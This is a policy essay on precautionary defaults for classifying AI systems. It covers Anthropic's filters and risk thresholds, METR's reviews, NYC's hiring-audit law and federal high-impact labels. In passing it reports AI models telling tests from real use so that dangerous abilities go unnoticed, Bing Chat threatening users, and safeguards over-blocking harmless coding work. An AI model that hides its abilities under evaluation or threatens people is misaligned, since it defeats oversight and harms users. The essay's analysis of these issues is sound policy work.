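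Stronger safeguards have hindered security researchers and ordinary programmers in a different way. Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. The model's new classifier blocked that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic said the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate with that warning.

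A later comparison indicates how much safeguards can reduce a model's performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any difference in their scores comes from the safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about Anthropic's published results, the software developer paddo (2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that reacted to tasks with no cybersecurity content. A regulator could ask for this kind of paired test because it isolates the effect of the safeguards. It would still need a separate figure for each profession, since an average over ordinary programming tasks is a poor measure of how the safeguards affect a security researcher's work.

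Fallbacks can create their own risk. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests on the 5.1 models ran on the weaker model to which the safeguards had passed the task. A cautious default should therefore include a check on the fallback.

At launch, Fable 5 also had safeguards against using it to develop frontier language models. Users see a notice when the biology and cyber filters fire, but these safeguards worked silently. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters but calls the silent safeguards damaging. The objection is fair, since a researcher who doesn't know about a restriction cannot appeal against it or choose another tool.

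The filters also use computing power, because a second model reads each exchange. In its 2025 report, Anthropic described the extra amount only as "moderate". Prices do not help to measure it, since they also reflect competition and the main model's efficiency.

Attempts at misuse and the size of the possible harm, on the other hand, are reasons to use the filters. Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, WDBO reports, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. This shows that at least some people make the requests the filters are meant to stop, though not that they could have carried out an attack.

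Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report suggests that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected losses. Proportionally, adding even 0.001 percentage points to the annual chance would add hundreds of millions a year. Avoiding that loss justifies wrongly blocking many questions, but it may not justify seriously delaying new medicines. The probability is also extremely uncertain. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from new biological weapons that range from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference, and thinks even the high end is too low.

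### METR's reviews

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has examined how well Anthropic supports its own risk ratings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covers misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards or training.

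They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on unpublished examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A person can believe that a danger is small and still find that nobody has ruled it out, and the 2025 policy was written for that situation. Limited capability is also only a temporary reason to think the risk is low, since each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

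The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion in response to its comments.

METR had much greater access for a second assessment, in November. Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model reaches if automation doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic held that its research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

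*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR put the acceleration in October at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold of 2 as crossed when it released the 5.2 models. Because 1.9 is below 2, a company that asks whether it has definitely crossed the threshold can answer no and leave its safeguards as they are. Under the May 2025 wording, the question would have been whether the models were sufficiently far below the threshold. With that much uncertainty, the answer would also have been no, but that answer leads to stronger safeguards.

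Readers cannot easily settle the disagreement for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, given that the report is about the dangers of moving too fast, but because of the redactions the public has to rely on METR's summary.

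### Who sets the threshold

A company that sets its own precautionary default can also change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold. The Next Web reports that, by the company's own account, they may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

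This threshold is separate from the one that governed Opus 4 and concerns attackers with more skill and money. Anthropic kept its strict biology filters after the change. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic said it held its judgment "with some uncertainty" and gave the model the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The new wording therefore seems to have spared the company a further set of obligations without removing any existing protection.

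Mowshowitz expects companies to amend or work around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous, however the threshold is worded. He thinks the decisions so far have been mostly good, but he still wants companies to honour thresholds they now think are mistaken, because people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons to make an exception.

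The best reply, which Mowshowitz partly accepts, is that a company that could never relax a rule would never dare to write a strict one. Early thresholds were guesses about technology that did not yet exist, and some were bound to be badly drawn. Amodei adds that Anthropic's record should count, citing its aggressive biology filters and the delayed release of Mythos, which he says cost it a good deal of business. That record is reasonable evidence of good faith, but it is less useful for predicting what Anthropic will do under heavier pressure, or what a less careful company would do with the same freedom.

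The test results for Mythos 5.2 show how much room for judgment remains. In one exercise, 16 people used the model on a project involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet no team's report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic could address this by announcing before the next test what score would count as reaching the threshold. It could still change that score later, but everyone would see the change.

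By the end of 2026, both companies were applying caution at earlier stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. Each review requires a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. A model without an adequate case stays at its current stage. Unlike a label assigned on release day, this process covers the period when a model may already be writing code and running experiments inside the company.

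On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In June, the company had preferred crude filters to a delay of weeks or months. The burden therefore shifts from biologists and security researchers to everyone waiting for the next model. How long they wait depends on what counts as an improvement. The condition for ending the pause would be checkable if Anthropic stated in advance what share of dangerous requests the filters may miss and what share of legitimate requests in each profession they may block.

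## Deployers who classify their own systems: New York City and US federal agencies

Organisations that use AI often classify their own systems, just as AI companies classify the models they build. In New York City, each employer decides whether its hiring software falls under the city's bias-audit law. Each US federal agency decides whether its uses of AI are "high-impact". These deployers know better than any regulator how they use a system, but strict duties give them a reason to understate that use.

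### A law that depends on how much the tool counts

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", software that helps an employer choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for unequal results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

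The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this under the city's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had supported.

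Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. For example, the law covers an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decision and an interview and a written test 30% each, but not one that gives the score 30% and the interview and test 35% each. Most employers probably never write such weights down, so even an honest one may struggle to say which criterion counted most. Under the EU's draft guidelines, both employers would be using a high-risk system.

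### What a missing notice means

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how many employers visibly followed the law in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which hired Cornell graduates or ran leading internship programmes. The students acted as job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its pages on two recruitment sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

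The study found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The study could not establish that any of the remaining employers, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. It lists seven possible reasons for finding no audit or notice, which have different legal consequences.

| Possible reason | Would the employer be in breach? |
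|---|---|
| It uses no covered tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | Not for the notice, but it must still post the audit |
| It has posted the documents where people struggle to find them | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

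Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they cannot tell which employers the law covers. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, so it could lawfully post nothing. Another had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

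The published audits were suspiciously favourable. They compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, and US agencies that enforce discrimination law treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. One employer in the city had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool.

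Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense for an employer. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can comply by publishing a poor result, but publishing it may help somebody sue. A discrimination case could cost much more than the penalty for a single violation, which is at most $547,500 if the violation continues all year.

More audits have appeared since. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) found 116 that employers or employment agencies had made public by early November 2024. The number of employers using covered tools is unknown, so these audits could represent most of them or a small fraction.

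### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the first two years of enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about these tools.

The department received only two complaints, partly because the city's helpline misdirected callers. When the Comptroller's staff called the helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. But if the helpline lost real complaints at the same rate, only about eight people tried to complain, in a city with millions of workers. The number is probably so low because rejected applicants don't know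 that software helped reject them.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality and auditor independence. All 32 had published audits, which means they had already acted as though the law covered them, so neither review could find employers that had wrongly exempted themselves.

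The department rarely asked the city's technology office to help decide whether a tool was covered, although it had an arrangement for doing so. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The department agreed to 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and to part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a poor defence because it had no method that could have produced such evidence.

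A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over the department in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among the department's priorities. In a speech on AI last autumn, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes cases from his first months, which concern hidden fees, employment agencies and delivery workers' pay, not hiring software. In August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still said that enforcement of Local Law 144 could tighten if the department carried out the recommendations.

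### Federal uses that start with a presumption

The US government starts from a stricter position. In 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, which listed AI uses that agencies had to presume affected people's rights or safety. Its April 2025 replacement, M-25-21, lists uses presumed to be "high-impact". According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, this single category replaced the two earlier ones and kept many of the same duties. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a meaningful chance to intervene.

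An agency can rebut the presumption by determining that a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact, and the special duties then do not apply. The memorandum, in a copy posted by the ACLU (2025), requires a process for "determining and documenting" high-impact uses and central tracking of the determinations. But the officials who make the determinations work for the same agency as the office that wants to use the system.

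The definition also changed. In 2024, the test was whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the new test as whether the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Some accounts of agencies' reasoning instead refer to "the principal basis". A decision can have several principal bases, so an official who looks for a single one will exclude more systems.

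An agency that accepts the high-impact label can still avoid particular duties through a waiver. According to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the agency's Chief AI Officer must assess the risks of the specific system in its context and determine in writing that a duty would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, and must publish a summary of each active waiver and the reasons for it. If the use is secret, the agency must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many duties it has waived for each.

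Overturning the presumption frees an agency from more duties than a waiver does, and with less publicity. The guidance does not require the agency to publish a separate summary of why it decided that a listed use is not high-impact. An agency that finds one duty inconvenient may therefore do better to dispute the high-impact label than to request a waiver.

The official who grants waivers also has mixed incentives. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and makes them responsible for reducing the risks of higher-impact AI. An officer who is enthusiastic about AI may understand it well but judge poorly when to waive a test.

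### What agencies reported

Federal agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The figures below come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt the 2025 inventory from OMB's data.

| Status in the 2025 inventory | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 445 | 12.3% |
| Presumed high-impact, but the agency determined otherwise | 110 | 3.0% |
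| All others | 3,056 | 84.6% |
| Total | 3,611 | 100% |

AI Analytics gives no count of uses whose status is still undecided. Any such uses are in the last group, along with software that agencies have examined and found harmless, so it is impossible to tell how many systems are waiting for a decision, or for how long.

Agencies clearly do overturn this default, whereas it is not clear that AI companies lift their precautionary labels. Agencies overturned about a fifth of the presumptions if all 445 high-impact uses were on OMB's list, and a larger share if some were not. That may be reasonable for a broad list, but judging whether it is would require knowing the reasons behind each decision.

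The Department of Veterans Affairs classified 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services classified only two of its 447. Their shares should differ, because Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system and much of the work at Health and Human Services is research and administration. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 89 health and medical uses at Health and Human Services, and it would be surprising if at most two of them seriously affected anyone.

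NASA, which reported only one of its 425 uses as high-impact, has a better explanation for its low figure. A spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that most of NASA's systems were still in research because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight. The agency had identified three uses as potentially high-impact but decided after assessment that they did not meet the criteria.

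### The FBI's threat triage

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had previously flagged as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats.

FBI agents, not the software, decide whether to investigate somebody, and under the 2025 definition that could be enough to justify removing the system's label. The argument for keeping the label is that triage determines which threats agents look at first. If the software ranks a real threat too low, agents may reach it too late, and if it ranks a harmless person too high, they may investigate that person. The software could "significantly influence" both outcomes without being the principal basis for the final decision.

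According to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*, the FBI lists 27 law-enforcement uses of AI and calls nine of them high-impact. It therefore acknowledges that some of its systems are risky. The downgrade of the triage system may be a correct application of a weaker test, in which case the critics are objecting to the definition.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, considers the principal-basis test extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier federal policy, told FedScoop that it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would rather ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to determine. That test would cover many trivial uses, so it suits light duties better than burdensome ones. Illinois has taken roughly this approach since January 2026. Cunningham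 and Witt report that employers there must tell employees when they use AI for covered employment decisions, and that the state requires no bias audit. The state has postponed its detailed rules on how to give that notice.

A high-impact label also doesn't guarantee that the required safeguards are in place. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics counted only 16 high-impact uses with an established appeal process and 317 for which the agency had said nothing about appeals. Some of the blanks are legitimate, because agencies did not have to fill in these fields for systems still in development. The inventories also came out in January 2026, before the April deadline for putting the safeguards in place. As in New York, a blank may mean either that a safeguard is missing or that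 nobody reported it.

### When silence should count as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that firms cannot hide unfavorable information by staying silent. If a seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost, and buyers know this, then buyers should assume the worst of a seller who offers no proof.

Suppose ten employers each use a hiring tool with a different bias score, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and applicants prefer less biased tools. If no employer publishes its score, applicants assume the average, 5.5. Employers with scores of 1 to 5 beat that average, so they publish. The average among the rest is now 8, so those with scores of 6 and 7 publish too. The remaining three average 9, so the employer with a score of 8 publishes, and then the one with 9. Applicants can then infer that the last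 employer has a score of 10.

This process, called unravelling, can stop early if publication is expensive. Suppose publishing costs an employer as much as having applicants think its tool is two points worse. The employers with scores of 1 to 5 still publish, but the one with a score of 6 would improve its reputation by only two points, from 8 to 6. That gain only offsets the cost, so half of the employers stay silent. In New York, the cost also rises as the result gets worse, because a bad audit is more useful to someone bringing a discrimination case.

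Employers without a tool are a bigger problem. Suppose 30 of them join the original ten, each with a bias score of zero but no way to prove that they use no tool, and publishing is again free. If all 40 are silent, the average score is about 1.4, so only the employer with a score of 1 gains by publishing. The other nine employers with tools stay silent, and applicants who reason perfectly will still think a silent employer is nearly harmless. A declaration that an employer uses no hiring software would separate the 30 from the rest, if somebody checked it.

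The argument also assumes that employers know their own results. An employer can avoid knowing them by never commissioning an audit, which leaves it with no bad results to conceal. The argument also requires proof that outsiders can check. They can recalculate a ratio from the data, but they cannot easily check a claim that a manager gave the interview slightly more weight than the score.

Finally, deployers have to face some consequence for disclosing nothing. The students in the Cornell study often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and few job seekers would search that long or turn down an interview over a missing audit. Members of the public have even less choice with federal agencies. A veteran who dislikes how the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI cannot take the claim to another department. An agency therefore loses little by leaving a field blank unless OMB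 or Congress reacts.

### Penalty defaults

A rule can penalize silence when nobody else does. In 1989, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described such rules in contract law, calling them penalty defaults. Courts often fill a gap in a contract with the term that most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed party would dislike, to give that party a reason to reveal what it knows and agree on a different term.

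Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because, in its view, the miller had not told the carrier about the special circumstances. Under that rule, a miller who would suffer unusually large losses has to say so in advance, so the carrier can take more care or charge more. Without the rule, the miller might keep quiet and get the extra care at the ordinary price.

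New York could follow the EU's draft rule on vaguely described purposes by presuming that Local Law 144 covers any software that scores or ranks candidates, unless the employer files a signed account of how it uses the output. If an audit cost $20,000 a year and the account cost $1,000 to prepare, an employer with a minor tool would file the account. An employer that did not file would be covered, whatever its reason, and the city could enforce the law without first proving how much the tool influenced decisions.

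An employer whose tool decides nearly everything could still save $19,000 a year by filing a false account. The maximum penalty for a single violation that lasts all year is $547,500, so lying saves money on average if the chance of being caught is below about 3.5%. Judging by its first two years, the department would probably have caught a smaller share than that. The presumption would therefore need random checks of the accounts, which the department could carry out through the interviews and demonstrations it has promised.

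The duties attached to the default must also be burdensome, because an agency that can label a system high-impact and then leave the safeguard fields blank has little reason to explain why the label is wrong. But if filing an account protects the employer and takes almost no effort, the city may receive thousands of uninformative ones, much as FinCEN receives defensive reports from banks.

A penalty default is unfair to a party that does not have the information. A small employer may not know whether the recruitment platform it rents uses machine learning, and the vendor may refuse to say. The presumption would make that employer pay for an audit it may not need. But it would also give the employer a reason to demand an answer before renewing the contract, and give a vendor that wanted to keep its customers a reason to provide one.

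### Telling strategy from confusion

An employer can fail to post an audit because it is confused about the law or because it is being deliberately vague, and the two problems need different remedies. A clearer rule and someone to ask would help a confused employer, but a deliberately vague one would use the clearer rule to choose its wording, so it needs a reason to fear being caught. New York has evidence of both problems. The clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and kept it private were not confused about whether the law applied. The employer that posted an audit while denying that it had to may have been unsure and cautious.

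Deployers who misclassify systems out of confusion should make errors in both directions, while strategic ones should mostly make errors that save them work. Congress's audit office, GAO, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' AI inventories for 2022. Two inventories listed uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. These errors look like confusion, because an agency gains nothing by listing ordinary software as AI.

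The changes between the 2024 and 2025 inventories are more lopsided. Agencies removed the label from 32 of the 207 matched uses that had it (15%) and added it to eight of the roughly 800 that did not (1%). Random confusion is unlikely to produce that pattern, but the narrower definition could, so the comparison cannot show whether agencies acted in bad faith. In a fairer test, independent reviewers would apply the 2025 definition to a sample of both groups without knowing what each agency had decided.

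The timing of label changes can also help explain them. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, by which they had to put safeguards in place or stop using high-impact systems, and that some removed the high-impact label. Agencies may have been trying to escape the duties, or the deadline may have prompted their first careful review. A careful review should also have found some systems that wrongly lacked the label.

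A regulator can also compare what a deployer tells different audiences. If an employer signed a contract in which the software vendor promises to cut the time recruiters spend reading applications by 80%, the employer's claim that the software plays a minor part is hard to believe. Documents from before the law came into force are especially informative because nobody wrote them with the legal test in mind.

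The regulator could help find out whether employers that haven't posted audits are confused about the rules by writing to a random half of them with a one-page explanation and an offer to classify their tools quickly and for free. If many of them then posted audits, confusion was probably a large part of the problem. If hardly any replied, the regulator would have good reason to inspect a sample, though some of these employers would turn out to have no tool.

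The most direct evidence is what people do with the output. Recruiters who interview the software's top five in 98 of 100 searches may be following it blindly, or the software may be good at predicting whom they would choose. To find out, an employer could randomly swap the order of applicants with nearly equal scores. If the applicant placed higher gets the interview much more often, the ranking influences the decision, whatever weight the employer says it has. The FBI could run a similar check on threats with nearly equal scores, provided this didn't delay urgent ones.

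## Which way the default should lean: the arguments and a worked calculation

A regulator can treat an unclassified AI system as high-risk, treat it as ordinary until someone shows that it does harm, or give it a temporary status and review it on a set date. All three choices have serious defenders, and governments have not settled on one. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), some Trump administration officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug" only a couple of months after the administration had proposed a light-touch national framework.

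### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which deliberately recommends no policy.

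The reasons the evidence is slow still matter to this choice, because waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Time alone won't remove two obstacles to learning. Developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests to themselves. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release.

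*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof favours the companies that hold the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies against recording dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation. The comparison shows that an industry can abuse a demand for evidence, but the same demand may still be reasonable when others make it.

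They also warn that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

Their proposal is milder than treating every unknown system as dangerous. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it, such as requirements to register a model or report incidents. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, since these rules produce the missing evidence. If a registration threshold includes a company it shouldn't, that company does some needless paperwork, a burden they consider practically negligible.

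This is convincing for a registration form, but less so for independent risk assessments, which are also among their 15 proposals, because those need assessors. In Europe, firms can wait a long time for a notified body to assess them.

### Worst cases and permanent harm

A more general argument for caution is the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) asks when regulators should follow it, and borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A either pays you $100 or gets you shot. Option B either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, maximin favours B. If you know that the chance of being shot is one in ten million, A may be better.

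Gardiner takes from John Rawls's theory of justice three conditions for using the rule: nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the chooser cares little about the gains lost by being cautious, and the riskier option could have an unacceptable outcome. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

Hiring software mostly fails the first condition, because a regulator can test it with paired CVs, estimate how often it discriminates and use the ordinary break-even formula. Help with biological weapons fits the first and third conditions much better. The second condition is difficult to meet in both cases because, as Sunstein notes, removing every worst case from AI would also mean losing very large gains in money, health and safety. But the size of that loss depends on what the default requires. A ban removes nearly all of a system's benefits, while a duty to keep logs removes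 very little. Maximin is therefore a much better argument for duties like logging than for bans.

Economists often object that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes probabilities that nobody has in these cases. A stronger objection, which he also raises, is that a society that spends heavily on removing one potential catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left for other serious dangers, including some with a 90% chance of happening. Similarly, a review office that puts all its staff on one frightening AI system has no one left to review the others.

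Regulators can sometimes decide without knowing the probabilities. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worthwhile because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein says the rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" but attractive under certain conditions. The 2024 essay ends more cautiously. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if people end up taking too many, when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

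Permanent harm is a separate reason for caution, and it applies even when the probabilities are known. Suppose an AI system would bring one unit of benefit a year for ten years if it is harmless. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it brings no benefit and does 50 units of permanent harm. Releasing it now is worth 4 units on average, which is better than a permanent ban, worth zero. But if a one-year study would show whether the system is dangerous, waiting for the result is worth 8.1 units on average, about twice as much as immediate release.

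Waiting loses its advantage under different assumptions. If people could spot the harm quickly and repair most of it, limiting the loss to 5 units, immediate release would be worth 8.5 units. If the study took six years, waiting would be worth 3.6 units, less than the 4 from immediate release. If nobody learned anything from the study and the regulator then released the system anyway, the year's delay would reduce the value from 4 units to 3.1. The case for holding a system back is therefore good when the harm is permanent and somebody is finding out whether it will occur.

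Delay can do permanent harm too. A person with diabetes may lose their sight while software that would have detected the damage waits for approval.

### What precaution costs

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that precaution treats new technology as "guilty until proven innocent". Thierer takes a definition of the principle from Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), under which regulators should act against potential harms even when it is unclear how, or whether, they would occur. Thierer argues that the harm from doing so is mostly invisible, because nobody can name the patients whom an unbuilt product would have helped. Thierer also argues that developers learn to make products safe by using them and correcting failures, so a rule written in advance may address an imagined problem and miss the real one.

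Sunstein made a related argument years before the essay on uncertainty. Most decisions carry risks whichever option is chosen, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid every step, "including no step at all", as Sunstein writes in *The Paralyzing Principle*. For example, a regulator who delays a medical product to avoid one danger leaves patients exposed to another. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein therefore wants regulators to look broadly at the risks a decision affects.

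This argument defeats precaution as a universal principle. It is much weaker against a strict default that covers one class of systems and that those systems can leave quickly, since a regulator can weigh the risks on both sides before choosing the class. Thierer also accepts some strict defaults, for harms such as those that are highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. But Thierer thinks most algorithmic failures are far more mundane.

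*Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 law journal article, supports the general complaint. It says that, more often than not, the instinct to legislate is stronger than the case for legislating.

People can learn from a failure only if somebody notices it. New York received two complaints about hiring software in two years, which suggests that rejected applicants seldom notice. Thierer relies on courts, product recalls and consumer law to deal with harm after it happens. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing liability law can do this for general-purpose AI, because the harm is hard to trace to a design choice and several companies may share responsibility. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on this point, because without records of what a system did, neither its developer nor a court can learn much from its mistakes.

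Thierer is more persuasive about who bears the burden of regulation. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he warned that small firms struggle most with complicated rules, and that states could end up with dozens of different definitions of "high risk". Casper and colleagues reply to the complaint about burdens that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take many of the measures they list. That is a good answer for companies of that size, but it doesn't address the burden on a 30-person firm that rents a recruitment platform and doesn't know how it works.

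The two sides are closer on disclosure than their language suggests. Thierer told the subcommittee that Congress could consider new federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules, while blocking state laws that demand AI audits or impact assessments. Casper and colleagues want both disclosure and assessments. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about compulsory assessments, which are also the duties that use up reviewers' time.

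### A temporary status with an end date

In *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Richard Stewart rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle because uncertainty alone does not justify restrictions. But he thinks regulators should allow for people's aversion to large harms and for the value of getting more information before a risky activity goes ahead. One way to do this is to give an AI system a provisional status, which carries some duties while somebody gathers the facts and ends on a fixed date.

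One good reason for an end date is that confident judgments can later prove wrong. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster applied maximin to nuclear power and dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options". Sunstein quotes the line as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies. Solar power later grew by roughly 25% a year while forecasters kept predicting it would level off, as Winter and Bullock recount in *Radical Optionality*.

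Rules can also become outdated. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17% had been updated only once. Some of those rules probably never needed changing, but a definition of high-risk AI written in 2026 almost certainly will need to be updated.

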